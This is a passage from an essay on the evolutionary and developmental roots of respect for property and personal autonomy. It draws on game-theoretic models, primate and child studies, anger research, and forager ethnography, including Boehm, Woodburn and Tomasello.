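The comparison has some weaknesses. The children were in the same room as a classmate who could complain, and sometimes did, while a closed door separated the apes. Twelve other chimpanzees would not take part. Partners also took turns waiting, so a child who took everything could expect the same treatment on the next trial. The apes could have expected this too, but it didn't restrain them. Two apes who each took everything when they could would end up with about as much as two who respected each other's food, so they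 had little to gain from a rule against taking it.

Respect for ownership is better tested when the owner is absent. In *Children's respect for ownership across diverse societies* (2019), Kanngiesser, Rossano and colleagues tested 152 children aged five to seven in four societies, including groups in Kenya, Namibia and Germany. They gave each child one side of an apparatus and marked the items with colours. Most children took their own items and left their partner's when the partner was present. Some children in every society still did so after the partner had gone, but the proportion varied considerably between societies.

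So some children hold back even when nobody is there to stop them. The bourgeois model does not explain this, because its intruders yield only to an owner who will fight, though the children might still worry about what happens when the partner returns. The differences between societies also suggest that children learn a good part of this restraint from the people around them. *Late Emergence of the First Possession Heuristic* (Kanngiesser, Rossano and Tomasello, 2015) reports a similar difference for the rule that the first to hold a thing owns it. Kikuyu children in Kenya used the rule more as they got older, and at eight or nine they used it about as much as German five-year-olds did. If the rule were simply an inborn bias, one would expect it to appear earlier and at more similar ages.

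Younger children who seem to respect another's possessions may just like having their own. In *Two- and three-year-olds consider ownership when selecting and allocating resources* (2019), children generally avoided another's things when they could have their own. But when the experimenters described the only alternatives as not belonging to the other party, the children no longer avoided that party's things. Liking their own things doesn't explain the German four-year-olds' restraint, because they could have taken their own sweets and their partner's as well.

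The anthropologist Pascal Boyer thinks that intuitions such as "this is hers" come from two mental systems working together. One deals with competition over resources, and many other species have something like it. The other deals with cooperation that benefits both sides. On this view, people do not need to learn a theory of property before they have these intuitions. The competitive system would account for the macaques, and the cooperative one might explain why some children leave an absent partner's things alone. If that is right, though, the sense that something belongs to a person could weaken when that person is no use as a partner, as with the man by the lake, who has little to offer his neighbour.

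### From things to persons

John Locke wrote in the seventeenth century that every man has a property in his own person. Later philosophers call this idea *self-ownership*, meaning that people have roughly the same rights over their bodies and labour as an owner has over a thing, including the right to exclude others. If people treat one another's bodies and lives as possessions, respect for autonomy might have developed from respect for property.

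Respect for possession and respect for autonomy have a similar form, which counts in favour of this idea. An intruder playing the bourgeois strategy retreats whether or not the owner needs the prize or uses it well, because ownership alone settles the contest. Groll wanted Bob's doctor to treat his refusal of the feeding tube in much the same way, and concern for his welfare alone would not have led her to do so.

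A body fits the model fairly well. Stronger people can take over someone's labour, as slaveholders did, so there is something to fight over, and nobody can seriously dispute who had the body first. Most people would also defend their bodies more fiercely than they would a patch of land. Because everyone has a body, a rule that each person controls their own does not create a class of people with nothing to lose, the problem Grafen raised about land.

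But the model would also work with other rules, and it gives no reason to expect people to decide for themselves rather than have their parents decide for them. "Elders decide for the young" is also a convention everyone can see and follow, and the young eventually become elders. "Husbands decide for wives" is less stable by Grafen's reasoning, since it leaves women on the losing side for life, but men who are strong enough can maintain it by force.

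A plan is harder to treat as a possession. The stronger neighbour can stop the man fishing, but she can't take his plan to fish and use it herself. A plan also has no visible boundary, so they could honestly disagree about whether his includes the bay where she keeps her nets. A way of life is harder still, because other people share it and have their own ideas about how it should go. People could agree that whoever must live with a decision gets to make it, but they would often have to argue about who that was.

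Children connect ownership with choice, though not quite as Locke did. *Why Children Believe They Are Owned* reports that children tend to say parents own their children, which most adults deny. It suggests that children think a being that can make its own choices cannot be owned, and that children can be owned because they are generally not allowed to make theirs. On this view, autonomy protects people from becoming property only if others already regard them as able to choose, so it would not protect someone whose stronger neighbour thinks he can't be trusted to run his own life.

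The bourgeois model is a good start at explaining why people do not take what belongs to others. It works without affection or a ruler, provided that the two sides are not too unequal and neither is desperate. It does not explain why the child leaves an absent partner's sweets alone, and under it the far stronger neighbour has no reason to leave the man his land.

It can also explain some restraint from meddling, if the man defends his working day as he would his land. Suppose making him farm is worth only 1 to her and losing a fight would still reduce her payoff by 10. The threshold is then 10/11, or about 0.91, so he can deter a mild busybody more easily than a thief. But suppose he is her brother, and his going hungry would harm her own fitness so much that making him farm is worth 20 to her. The threshold drops to 0.33, and she could expect to gain by forcing him even if she were the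 weaker of the two. Her reluctance to hurt him would make her less willing to fight, but she could still lock the boathouse without hurting him. This kind of deterrence therefore works least well on the people with the most at stake in his welfare.

The model doesn't cover helping others on their own terms, because an intruder can only attack or retreat. The two- and three-year-olds went slightly further, picking the other party's things more often when giving to that party than when taking for themselves. But giving people what they want, rather than what is already theirs, requires some idea of what they want and a reason to provide it.

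## Retaliation, reciprocity and resistance to domination

In the bourgeois model, an owner and an intruder meet once, and the owner can only fight. But neighbours on a lake meet for years, so a man who would lose any fight with his neighbour can still retaliate by refusing every winter to sell her smoked fish.

### Favours returned and favours refused

The biologist Trivers (1971), in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism*, explained how natural selection could favour helping unrelated individuals even when the act itself disadvantages the helper. Suppose a drowning man has a one in two chance of dying if nobody helps, and a rescuer would have a one in twenty chance of dying. If their positions are later reversed and the first man repays the rescue, each has swapped a one in two chance of dying for about one in ten, because each runs the one in twenty risk twice, once as rescuer and once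 while being rescued.

The rescued man would do even better if he never rescued anyone himself. So helping can last only if helpers stop helping people who don't repay them. Trivers thought that many human feelings evolved to manage this exchange of help, including gratitude, guilt, and "moralistic aggression", his term for anger at people who take without giving back.

Some birds seem to favour neighbours that have helped them. Stevens and Duque (2016) describe an experiment with flycatchers, which mob owls that come near their nests. Each of 32 pairs had one set of neighbours that had helped it against an owl and another set that had not. When both sets later needed help, 30 pairs attacked the owl near their former helpers, two stayed at home, and none went to the other neighbours.

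Trivers also saw that strong dominance hinders reciprocity, which requires the weaker animal to have some favour to offer that the stronger one could not simply take.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton modeled reciprocity as a repeated *prisoner's dilemma* in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981). In every round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing, so in a single round a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does. Axelrod invited people to submit strategies for the repeated game and ran them against each other on a computer. The winner was *tit for tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

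With these payoffs, defectors cannot invade a population playing tit for tat as long as the chance of another round is at least two in three. But tit for tat is not evolutionarily stable in the strict sense, because players who always cooperate do just as well alongside it, and if they become common enough by chance, defectors can exploit them. Universal defection is stable, so cooperation needs a way to start. Axelrod and Hamilton suggested that it began among relatives, or among small clusters of cooperators who dealt mostly with one another.

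### When patience is enough

The two players in Axelrod and Hamilton's game are equally powerful. For unequal neighbours, it helps to look only at the stronger one's payoffs. She gets *R* in each season when both hold back, *T* in a season when she exploits the weaker one, and *P* in every season after he has broken off relations. Her weight on the future, *δ*, is how much a payoff next season is worth to her compared with the same payoff now. It reflects her patience and the chance that they will still be neighbours.

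If she always holds back, she gets *R* + *δR* + *δ*²*R* and so on, which adds up to *R*/(1 − *δ*). If she exploits him now and he never deals with her again, she gets *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). Holding back is at least as good when

*R*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* gives *R* ≥ (1 − *δ*)*T* + *δP*, and rearranging that gives

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

Suppose *T* is 5 and *R* is 3. The last column assumes she is perfectly patient and discounts the future only because he might move away or die.

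| Her payoff after a breakdown (*P*) | Lowest weight on the future that restrains her | How long she must expect them to be neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 seasons |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3 seasons |
| 2.9 | 0.95 | 21 seasons |
| 3 or more | None is high enough | No length is enough |

If she loses nothing when he withdraws, meaning *P* is at least 3, she does better to exploit him for even a very small gain, no matter how patient she is. She might lose nothing because she can buy smoked fish just as cheaply from someone else, or because she never liked fish.

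He can lower *P* by withdrawing something she wants or by harming her, such as by burning down her boathouse. But she also has to believe he will do it. Suppose she takes all but one fish of his daily catch, and without her boat he would catch none. Breaking off relations would hurt him more than putting up with her, so she may reasonably doubt that he ever will. If she can keep taking his catch by force, relations never break down and she gets 5 every season, which was roughly the plantation owner's position.

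Like the bourgeois model, the repeated game can support rules that have nothing to do with freedom. Game theorists have proved, in a family of results known as *folk theorems*, that patient players can sustain almost any arrangement that leaves each of them better off than the worst the others could force on them. The rule people end up with depends on what makes them retaliate.

Reciprocity gives someone who helps in the hope of getting help back a reason to find out what the other person wants. People return a favour only if they value it, and a man who wants to fish is unlikely to be grateful for a plough.

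### What makes people angry

Aaron Sell, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued in *Formidability and the Logic of Human Anger* (2009) that anger evolved as a way of bargaining for better treatment. An angry person threatens to harm others or stop helping them unless they give more weight to the angry person's welfare. If this is right, people who are better able to harm or help others should get angry more easily and feel entitled to better treatment, because anger works better for them.

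They tested this on American students, and *Do Individuals Calibrate their Personalities to their Physical Characteristics?* (2012), an Edinburgh master's dissertation, lists the results. Among 62 men, the weight a man could lift correlated with how prone he was to anger (*r* = .38) and how often he had fought (*r* = .47). In a second sample of 125 men and 156 women, the stronger men again reported more anger, and they also felt entitled to better treatment (*r* = .31). Strength predicted none of this in women, but women who thought themselves attractive were somewhat more prone to anger (*r* = .23) and felt more entitled (*r* = .31). These effects are modest. Strength accounts for about 22 per cent of the variation in how often the men had fought, and women's view of their own attractiveness accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in their proneness to anger.

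Sell, Hone and Pound (2012), in *The Importance of Physical Strength to Human Males*, report similar patterns among the Aka of the Central African Republic and the Tsimane of Bolivia. They also argue that chest strength predicts anger better than leg strength, as expected if fighting is what matters. But in the analysis they report, even the effect of chest strength is not statistically significant.

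European studies have mostly failed to find the link. In *Disgust, Anger, and Aggression*, a preregistered study, Tybur, Molho and colleagues measured the strength of 91 Dutch men and found a correlation with anger proneness of only .13. With a sample of this size, that result is compatible with both zero and the .27 they had expected from earlier work. They cite a study of Scottish and German men that also found little evidence of a link. The Edinburgh dissertation found no link between physique and aggression in its 147 participants. Tybur and colleagues suggest that strength may matter less in countries where people leave disputes to the authorities. The early estimates may also have been too high.

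The evidence about what triggers anger is better. In *The grammar of anger*, Sell, Sznycer and colleagues (2017) use the term *welfare tradeoff ratio* for the weight one person gives to another's welfare when their interests conflict. Someone with a ratio of one half towards you would impose a loss of 2 on you to gain 1, but not a loss of 9 to gain 4. In 23 experiments across six cultures, including the Shuar of the Ecuadorian Amazon, people expected to be angrier when the harm to them was large, when the offender gained little by it, and when the offender knew whom he was harming.

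Righi and Silva Júnior (2025) repeated some of these experiments with 225 Brazilians in *Comparing predictions of anger in conflict situations*. In one story, a stranger pushes ahead of you at a public telephone and makes you miss your bus. Participants' anger fell by 0.86 points (on a scale from −3 to +3) if they learned that the call had saved the stranger 5,000 reais, but hardly changed if the sum was 5 reais (*d* = 0.55, a medium difference). In another story, a classmate puts a cockroach in your lunch. Anger rose by 1.67 points if participants learned that he knew whose lunch it was, but hardly changed if they learned that he didn't (*d* = 1.37, a large difference). The harm was the same in both versions of each story, so participants were reacting to how little the offender seemed to care about them.

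This makes resistance to paternalism hard to explain, because the parents pushing broccoli care a great deal about their daughter's welfare. If anger were only a demand that others give one's welfare more weight, she would have nothing to be angry about. Sell and colleagues use "respect" to mean the weight someone places on a person's welfare, which is close to what Darwall calls care. The theory can partly explain her complaint, since Sell, Hone and Pound list signs that someone thinks you weak, ineffectual or unworthy of trust among anger's triggers, and people who meddle often do think that. But she might be just as annoyed if her parents thought her competent but wrong about broccoli.

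Anger is also a poor defence for people who can't punish the other person. *Strength is negatively associated with depression* points out that the other person may then carry on, or hit back. The man by the lake might be wiser to keep his temper if he is alone.

### Strength in numbers

In a passage quoted on P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm observes that the African great apes have marked dominance hierarchies, and so do people who live under chiefs, kings and states. Yet many small societies have nobody in charge. Boehm thought that people in these societies wanted to dominate as much as anyone else does, but wanted even more not to be dominated, so they joined forces against anyone who tried. He called the result a *reverse dominance hierarchy*, in which the group dominates its would-be leaders. According to a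 review in American Scientist, ordinary members stay vigilant and use aggression to keep them in check.

In 1993, Boehm surveyed reports on 48 small-scale societies and found that people used a range of methods to restrain men who tried to dominate them. They criticised or laughed at a man who acted superior, and ignored him if he gave orders. If he persisted, they might move away or throw him out, and occasionally they killed him. *The Inverted Pyramid* (2011), an essay on Boehm's book *Hierarchy in the Forest*, quotes him as calling this kind of equality "highly predictable wherever people live in small, locally autonomous" groups.

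Allies can change the odds in the earlier contest over land. The stronger neighbour would win 95 fights in 100 against the man alone, well above the 71 needed to make attacking worthwhile. If his brothers stand with him and her chance drops to 50 in 100, she does better to leave the land alone.

People outside the family have a less obvious reason to risk helping. *On the Evolutionary Origins of the Egalitarian Syndrome* (Gavrilets, 2012) offers one that requires neither kinship nor a returned favour. Individuals in small groups compete to leave descendants, so a bully who takes a victim's food becomes a stronger competitor to everyone else, and bystanders gain if the theft fails. In Gavrilets's model, selection could favour a readiness to side with victims, and inequality then fell sharply, provided that coalitions were very effective against bullies. This gives bystanders a selfish reason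 to protect a weak stranger, but only from someone who profits by mistreating him. It doesn't apply if the stronger neighbour makes the man farm but gains nothing herself, because she becomes no stronger as a competitor.

The primatologist Richard Wrangham gives killing a much larger role. In *The Goodness Paradox* (2019), he distinguishes *reactive* (hot-tempered) aggression from *proactive* (planned) aggression. Compared with chimpanzees, people rarely lash out, but they are very good at organised violence. Wrangham argues that language allowed men to plot against a violent bully and kill him at little risk to themselves. Over hundreds of thousands of years, these executions would have removed the genes of the most hot-tempered men and made the species tamer.

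There are well-documented cases of groups killing violent members. The anthropologist Richard Lee recorded how a group of !Kung in the Kalahari ambushed /Twi, a man who had killed several people, and shot him with poisoned arrows. After he died, men and women stabbed the body with spears so that they shared responsibility for the killing. Wrangham's evolutionary claim is harder to establish. He relies partly on the smaller faces and slighter build of later human skeletons, which resemble the differences between domesticated animals and their wild relatives, but diet or climate could have contributed to these changes.

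In Wrangham's account, men who could agree to kill a tyrant could also agree to kill anyone else who annoyed them. He thinks they used this power to enforce conformity and to control women and younger men, which he calls the "tyranny of the cousins", a phrase borrowed from the philosopher Ernest Gellner. Such a system may make people safer from one strong man but give them more to fear from everyone else.

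### Nobody gives orders

Some foragers go further than removing tyrants and avoid giving orders at all. The anthropologist James Woodburn, who lived with the Hadza of Tanzania, described several such societies in *Egalitarian Societies* (1982). He called them *immediate-return* societies because people eat what they get within a day or so and own little that takes long to make. People can find food without permission, and if they dislike how others treat them, they can move to another camp and lose almost nothing. Every man also has lethal weapons, so even a strong man is at risk when asleep or hunting alone, much as Hobbes supposed.

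The first two of these conditions concern a person's *outside option*, which is what they get if the relationship ends. A Hadza man whose companion becomes overbearing can carry out his threat to leave, because he loses so little by leaving. The man by the lake is in a weaker position, because his boat and nets took months to make and he can't easily carry them to another lake.

In *Foragers' Pursuit of Individual Autonomy* (1991), Peter Gardner compared the Paliyans, foragers he had studied in the hills of southern India, with similar peoples. He reported that Paliyans consider it disrespectful to boss someone, and that they avoid competing with one another or relying on one another much. Someone who feels pushed will usually walk away, even from a husband or wife. Gardner considered whether people like the Paliyans had become so independent partly because they repeatedly had to retreat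 from more powerful farming neighbours. If so, their way of life did not simply survive from the distant past.

These societies separate respect for a person's choices from respect for his property, which the last section considered together. Woodburn found that a Hadza hunter who brings in a large animal has little say in who gets the meat. Others expect a share and will demand it. So people who would never tell a man where to hunt readily claim most of what he kills. It is hard to see how their respect for his choices could have grown out of respect for his property, unless "property" here means only his own person.

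The !Kung custom of belittling a gift of meat is closer to the problem of paternalism. In 1969 Lee described buying a huge ox as a Christmas present for the people he was studying, who told him for days that it was a bag of bones. They belittle their own successful hunters' kills in the same way. One man told Lee that a young man who kills a lot of meat starts to think of himself as a chief and of everyone else as his servants. The !Kung, then, are wary of generosity as well as greed, because a man who feeds everyone may come to expect obedience.

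### Hating to be told

Jonathan Haidt used Boehm's work in *The Righteous Mind* (2012). Haidt argues that moral judgements grow out of a few evolved sensitivities, which he calls foundations, such as care for the suffering and loyalty to the group. He proposed an additional foundation, *liberty/oppression*, that would respond to signs that someone is trying to dominate others and move people to unite against that person.

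*Understanding Libertarian Morality* (2012), by the psychologist Ravi Iyer and colleagues including Haidt, compared 11,994 self-described libertarians with liberals and conservatives. The libertarians valued liberty more than the other groups did and scored lower on measures of empathy. This suggests that people can value freedom, at least as a principle, without being especially empathetic. But the participants were volunteers on a website, and endorsing liberty is much easier than refraining from interfering with other people. It is also unclear whether liberty belongs on Haidt's list of moral foundations, since a revised questionnaire that he and others published in 2023 omits it.

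The psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the term *reactance* in 1966 for the urge to restore a freedom that someone threatens or removes. The forbidden option becomes more attractive, and people may choose it just to prove that they can. James Pennebaker and Deborah Sanders tested this in 1976 by putting up notices in university toilets. Some were polite requests not to write on the walls, and others were bans. People wrote most on the bans that carried the name of a police security chief.

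Unwanted kindness can have a similar effect. In a 1966 experiment by Brehm and Ann Cole, students expected to rate another student's character, and some believed it was important to judge him impartially. These students were less willing to help him with a dull chore if he had first brought them a soft drink unasked, presumably because the gift put pressure on a judgement that should have been free.

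Reactance could restrain someone whom threats would not. A sister who badly wants her brother to farm may risk a fight over it, as the payoffs in the last section implied. But if pushing him, even by nagging, makes him more determined to fish, then the more she cares about the outcome, the more reason she has to stop. This gives her a reason to be tactful, though, rather than to defer to his choice. If she could steer him without his noticing, by letting the boat rot, he would feel no reactance and she would have no reason to hold back.

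### Leaving others unruled

People can hate being ruled and still be willing to rule others. Some of the American colonists who rebelled in the name of liberty owned slaves, as Samuel Johnson pointed out in 1775, and most of the foragers Boehm described would have liked to dominate others if they could have done so without being punished.

The equality that Boehm described often stopped at adult men. Woodburn excluded Aboriginal Australian societies from his immediate-return group partly because older men there controlled whom women married. The men could treat one another as equals while each claimed authority over his female relatives. Women had a stronger position among the Hadza and the Paliyans, so forager equality was not a male privilege everywhere. But where men were united, women's dislike of being ruled did not stop the men from ruling them.

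We also can't assume that all early humans lived like the Hadza. Foragers on the Pacific coast of North America could catch and store salmon in bulk, which supported societies with hereditary nobles and slaves. More than 30,000 years ago, people at Sungir in Russia buried two children with thousands of ivory beads, which must have taken years of work and may be a sign of inherited rank. Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki (2022) argue in *Human Social Organization during the Late Pleistocene* that some societies of that period were probably large, settled and unequal. If so, selection may have favoured people who could adapt, dominating or submitting in unequal societies and insisting on equality in egalitarian ones. That flexibility would fit the historical record better than a fixed instinct for equality.

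A general norm against bossing could link resisting control to refraining from controlling others. If people object to anyone giving orders, even when the orders aren't directed at them, then what someone loses by bossing a weak man no longer depends only on how he can respond. In the repeated game, if the stronger neighbour loses only 0.1 a season without his fish, *P* is 2.9, and she has to give the future a weight of at least 0.95 for refraining to be worthwhile. If nine other people would each withdraw something worth as much to her, *P* falls to 2 and the threshold to 0.67. With nineteen others, the threshold falls to 0.5, even though he is no stronger and no more useful to her.

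People who only want to avoid being ruled themselves could still end up supporting such a norm. Nobody would join an alliance whose aim was to let one member give the orders, so the rule they can agree on has to bind all of them. Each also has some reason to enforce it early, before a man who bosses his weakest neighbour gathers followers and turns to the rest. Once the norm is common, a person who gives orders meets ridicule from childhood on, and may lose the habit without ever calculating the cost. (Whether that amounts to valuing other people's freedom for its own sake is a further question.)

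The norm would probably also cover meddling for someone's own good, which the models of fighting and theft explain badly. Bystanders can hear an order but can't see the motive behind it, and any would-be chief can claim to be acting for the good of the people he commands. A rule that allowed well-meant orders would therefore be easy to abuse, so people who mainly feared being dominated would do better with a rule that ignored good intentions. The !Kung treatment of generous hunters seems to follow roughly that logic. This account of how the norm arose is speculative, but it would explain why people resent even well-meant interference.

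Some experimental evidence suggests that people resent seeing others controlled. Sandra Sittenthaler and colleagues (2015) studied *vicarious reactance*, which people feel when they watch someone else lose a freedom. Participants who thought of themselves mainly as members of a group felt it strongly when the person was from their own group, but not when the person was an outsider.

The norm has the same limit, because it protects someone only if other people take offence on his or her behalf, and they may not do so for a wife, a slave or a foreigner. The weaker man is fairly safe from her orders if the neighbours around the lake regard him as one of themselves. Otherwise he has to rely on what he can withhold on his own.

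## Needing a willing partner

The stronger neighbour can buy smoked fish elsewhere or take it by force. But suppose she hunts deer and needs a second person to drive the animals towards her. She can force the man into the forest, but he could let the deer slip past and blame bad luck. Tomasello thinks early humans needed one another in roughly this way for about a quarter of a million years, and that mutual respect grew out of this need.

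### From foraging to respect

Other apes mostly find food alone. According to Tomasello's *Precís of a natural history of human morality* (2018), even when chimpanzees hunt monkeys in a group, each is trying to make the catch, and the one that succeeds gives up meat mainly because the others grab at it. Early humans may once have foraged in much this way. But the climate became cooler and drier, and ground-living monkeys such as baboons took much of the food humans had relied on. People turned to scavenging, and by perhaps 400,000 years ago they were getting most of their food by working together. Tomasello calls this collaboration *obligate* because anyone who couldn't find a partner had little to eat.

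People could choose whom to hunt with. They avoided the clumsy and those who hogged the meat, so everyone had reason to worry about what others thought of them. They also had reason to look after a good partner, because they needed that partner fit for the next hunt.

Tomasello thinks working together also taught people to see themselves and their partners as equivalent. In an antelope hunt, one person might chase while the other waited with a spear. Either could do either job, and both knew how each should be done. Both were necessary and the same standards applied to both, so in his view they deserved equal shares of the meat, while someone who had stayed behind deserved none.

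Before setting out, two partners could make a *joint commitment*, agreeing to do their parts and accepting that whoever let the other down would deserve blame. If one slacked, the other could protest before giving up on him. Tomasello regards this kind of protest as respectful because the protester treats the partner as someone who knows better and can correct himself, an assumption that a beating would not require.

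Tomasello calls the result *second-personal* morality, because it concerns what "I" and "you" owe each other. The final step came about 150,000 years ago, when groups grew larger and competed with one another. People had to cooperate with strangers from their own group, whom they recognised by shared customs. The obligations between partners became norms for every member, and people came to see them as objectively right.

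This history supports a distinction between two kinds of morality. In a morality of *sympathy*, one person puts another's interests ahead of their own. In a morality of *fairness*, people with competing interests look for a balance among everyone's interests, including their own. If the stronger neighbour gives a hungry man some venison, she acts from sympathy, and he can only be grateful. If they hunted the deer together and she keeps nearly all of it, he can fairly complain. Tomasello thinks that other apes feel some sympathy for their friends but that fairness may be uniquely human. Fairness is closer to what Darwall means by respect because it gives the other person a claim.

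Tomasello doubts that tit-for-tat could have produced this sense of a claim. Someone who receives a favour may feel grateful and return it without feeling that they owe it. Young children who fail to return a favour typically don't apologise or make excuses, which suggests they don't feel they have broken an obligation. Tomasello thinks exchange creates obligations only when both people already see themselves as part of a "we" that regulates how they treat each other.

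This argument is more convincing about psychology than about evolution. Trivers thought guilt evolved to maintain exchanges of help. If so, reciprocity could have favoured a sense of obligation over many generations, even though no single exchange of favours is enough to make a child feel obliged.

### What a partner can leave for

Baumard, André and Sperber (2013), in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, explain fairness mainly by partner choice. They argue that when people compete to be chosen for joint work, those who offer less than others get left out and those who offer more get exploited, so the best strategy is to share the burdens and benefits impartially.

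Suppose two people can bring home 20 kilos of meat together and nothing alone. Before they set out, one of them, picked by chance, proposes how to divide the meat. The other can accept or look for someone else. Searching takes time worth 1 kilo. With a new partner, he is as likely to make the proposal as to receive it, so he can expect 10 kilos on average, or 9 after subtracting the search time. The first proposer therefore has to offer him at least 9 and can keep no more than 11. The easier it is to find another partner, the closer the split comes to even.

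Now suppose the stronger neighbour always makes the proposal, and few other people want to hunt with the weaker man. His neighbour could still get 9 kilos with someone else. The last column shows a gentler bargain, in which each first gets what they could have had elsewhere and they split the rest equally.

| What he gets if he leaves | The least she must offer him | His share if they halve the gain |
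|---|---|---|
| 9 kilos | 9 kilos | 10 kilos |
| 6 kilos | 6 kilos | 8.5 kilos |
| 3 kilos | 3 kilos | 7 kilos |
| 0 kilos | 0 kilos | 5.5 kilos |

His work and her need for a partner are the same in every row, so his share falls only because his alternatives to working with her get worse.

So an account based on need still depends on rough equality, but in people's ability to leave rather than their ability to fight. Tomasello assumes this equality in a passage that Pettit quotes in *Naturalizing Tomasello's history of morality*, where he imagines early humans choosing partners in an egalitarian market with "more or less equal bargaining power". Someone whom many others wanted as a partner could have demanded more than half the meat.

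The same reasoning can apply to orders as well as meat. Suppose the man hates being told when to get up and whom to visit, and would give up 3 kilos of meat to avoid it. If he could get 9 kilos from an easygoing partner, a bossy one has to offer him 12. She will leave him alone unless bossing him is worth more than 3 kilos to her. The same holds if he could get only 3 kilos elsewhere, because she would then have to offer him 6 with orders or 3 without. In principle, a weak partner might lose most of his meat and still keep his freedom. But a man who is down to 3 kilos is probably hungry, and will put up with orders for much less extra meat. If she can stop him from leaving, as slaveholders did, she doesn't have to offer him anything for his obedience.

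Partner choice also doesn't easily explain how people treat those who have little to contribute. Warneken argues in *From partner choice to equity* that human fairness includes setting merit aside to help people in need. Competition for useful partners doesn't obviously reward such help.

### Marbles and grapes

Researchers can't observe how early humans chose partners, and Tomasello describes his history as "an imaginative reconstruction" with few artifacts to support it. Much of his evidence comes instead from comparing young children with chimpanzees.

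*Collaboration encourages equal sharing in children but not in chimpanzees* (Hamann, Warneken and colleagues, 2011) reports the best-known comparison. In the first study, pairs of two- or three-year-olds faced a board with two marbles at each end, which they wanted for a game. They had to pull both ends of a rope at once to bring the board within reach. As the board moved, one marble rolled across, leaving one child with three and the other with one. In a comparison condition, the children walked in and found the marbles already divided three to one. The child with three marbles gave one up more often when the two had pulled together.

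Work of any kind might make children more generous, so a second study, with 144 children, added a condition in which each child pulled a separate rope. Three-year-olds still shared most after pulling together, while two-year-olds shared about equally often in every condition.

The children might also have shared so that their partner would help again on the next turn. In a third study, the experimenters showed 24 pairs of three-year-olds that only one set of marbles was left, and included only children who understood that the game would then end. The lucky child evened up the marbles in nine of the 12 pairs who had worked together and in three of the 12 who had worked separately. This is good evidence against a purely strategic explanation, though the sample is small. Tomasello later wrote that children "almost never" even things up without collaboration, which is too strong, since the lucky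 child did so in a quarter of the pairs who had worked separately.

Hamann and colleagues tested 12 chimpanzees, each with two different partners, on a similar board baited with grapes. One grape fell onto a see-saw, which tipped it to one animal or the other. When only the lucky chimpanzee could work the see-saw, it took the grape in 98 per cent of trials. When the experimenters prevented it from getting the grape, it tipped the grape to its partner in 17 per cent. Whether the two had worked together made no difference in either case.

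The children had toys to share and the chimpanzees had food, which could explain some of the gap. In National Geographic's *Children share when they work together, chimps do not*, the researchers reply that children in another experiment shared food as readily as other items, and that the children loved the marbles. Hamann also maintained that the chimpanzees thoroughly understood the device, according to Science News' *Kids share, chimps stash*.

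It is harder to know how well pulling a rope together represents how foragers live. Science News points out that people in present-day foraging groups often swap things of similar value, such as berries for firewood, rather than work together on one task. If early humans did the same, they would have had fewer chances to learn that their roles were interchangeable. Large prey may also have been easy to share simply because a hunter can't eat a whole large animal before it rots, and so loses little by giving the rest away. The primatologists Carel van Schaik and Judith Burkart made this suggestion, which Tomasello welcomes in *Response to commentators* (2018).

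### Asking to leave

Experiments on joint commitment bear more directly on choice. In one that Tomasello describes, by Gräfenhain and colleagues (2009), an adult proposed a game to a three-year-old, who agreed to play. Someone then tempted the child away with a more enjoyable game. Most of the children acknowledged in some way that they were leaving. Some asked permission or apologised, while others just announced that they were going, or hesitated and looked anxiously at the adult. Two-year-olds didn't do this, and neither did three-year-olds who had played with the adult without first agreeing to. In a later experiment, the partner left instead. When he asked the children for permission, or at least told them he was going, they let him go without protest and waited longer for him to come back.

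In a comment on Tomasello's article, the philosopher Michael Bratman points out that a child who plays with an adult without an agreement is already collaborating. If that child feels no obligation to stay, the obligation must come at least partly from the assurances people give each other, which they can give without working together. But the three-year-olds in Hamann's study shared their marbles without having promised anything. Working together may be enough to make children share, but they may need to have made a promise before leaving a partner feels wrong.

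### Why an agreement binds

If obligations come from agreements, something has to explain why people treat agreements as binding. Darwall gives the example of someone who, without asking, starts walking beside you as if you were out for a walk together. This is presumptuous, because it was up to you whether to walk with him. Similarly, if the stronger neighbour were entitled to drag the man along on her hunt, his agreement would make no difference. Darwall concludes that partners must recognise each other's authority to decide for themselves before they can commit to anything, so this authority can't come from collaboration.

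Darwall also argues that a commitment between two people does not bind them, because they can dissolve it whenever they like and nobody else can settle a disagreement about what they promised. Tomasello came to accept this criticism. He replied that each pair of hunters belonged to a larger pool of possible partners, who would side with whoever had kept the commitment.

The pool of partners gives a promise some outside support, but it doesn't answer the first criticism, because its members would also need a reason to object when one person forced another. They could have objected for practical reasons, since reluctant hunters hunt badly and someone who forces one person to hunt may do it to others. People might therefore have avoided force long before anyone thought it was wrong, and have valued an agreement simply because it showed that the other person was willing. This answers Darwall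 if the question is how people came to avoid force, but it doesn't explain how they came to think that each person had the right to give or refuse consent.

Pettit, also a philosopher, doubts that anything in the story explains that. He breaks Tomasello's account of early humans into 32 steps and marks ten that use moral ideas such as respect, desert and guilt. Pettit argues that the rest still makes sense without those ten. People would still choose good partners, protest at bad ones and divide the meat evenly, because natural selection had inclined them to. We could say that they "respected" one another, but only in the way we say that a dog feels guilty about eating the children's chocolate.

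Tomasello replies that an account that works without moral ideas doesn't prove early humans lacked them. That is fair, but he still has no evidence that they had any. This matters for deference because hunters who behaved respectfully without moral ideas may never have thought of a choice as someone else's to make.

Pettit suggests that moral language may have begun when older people taught younger ones and gave their instructions weight by saying how people "ought" to treat each other. Tomasello thinks this mistakes the source of morality, because a child who obeys an adult is only giving way to power. He holds that people learn to respect a partner by working things out with someone of equal status, "where neither partner may force the issue". If Tomasello is right, the stronger neighbour is unlikely to learn respect from dealing with the weaker one. She would have to learn it among her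 equals and then apply it to him.

Three other commentators, Margaret Clark, Brian Earp and Molly Crockett, point out that many obligations hold between people who are far from equal. It is worse for a mother who could easily feed her hungry child not to do so than for a restaurant owner not to feed the same child. The child has done no work for either of them. Interchangeable roles can't explain what the mother owes, though ordinary affection might.

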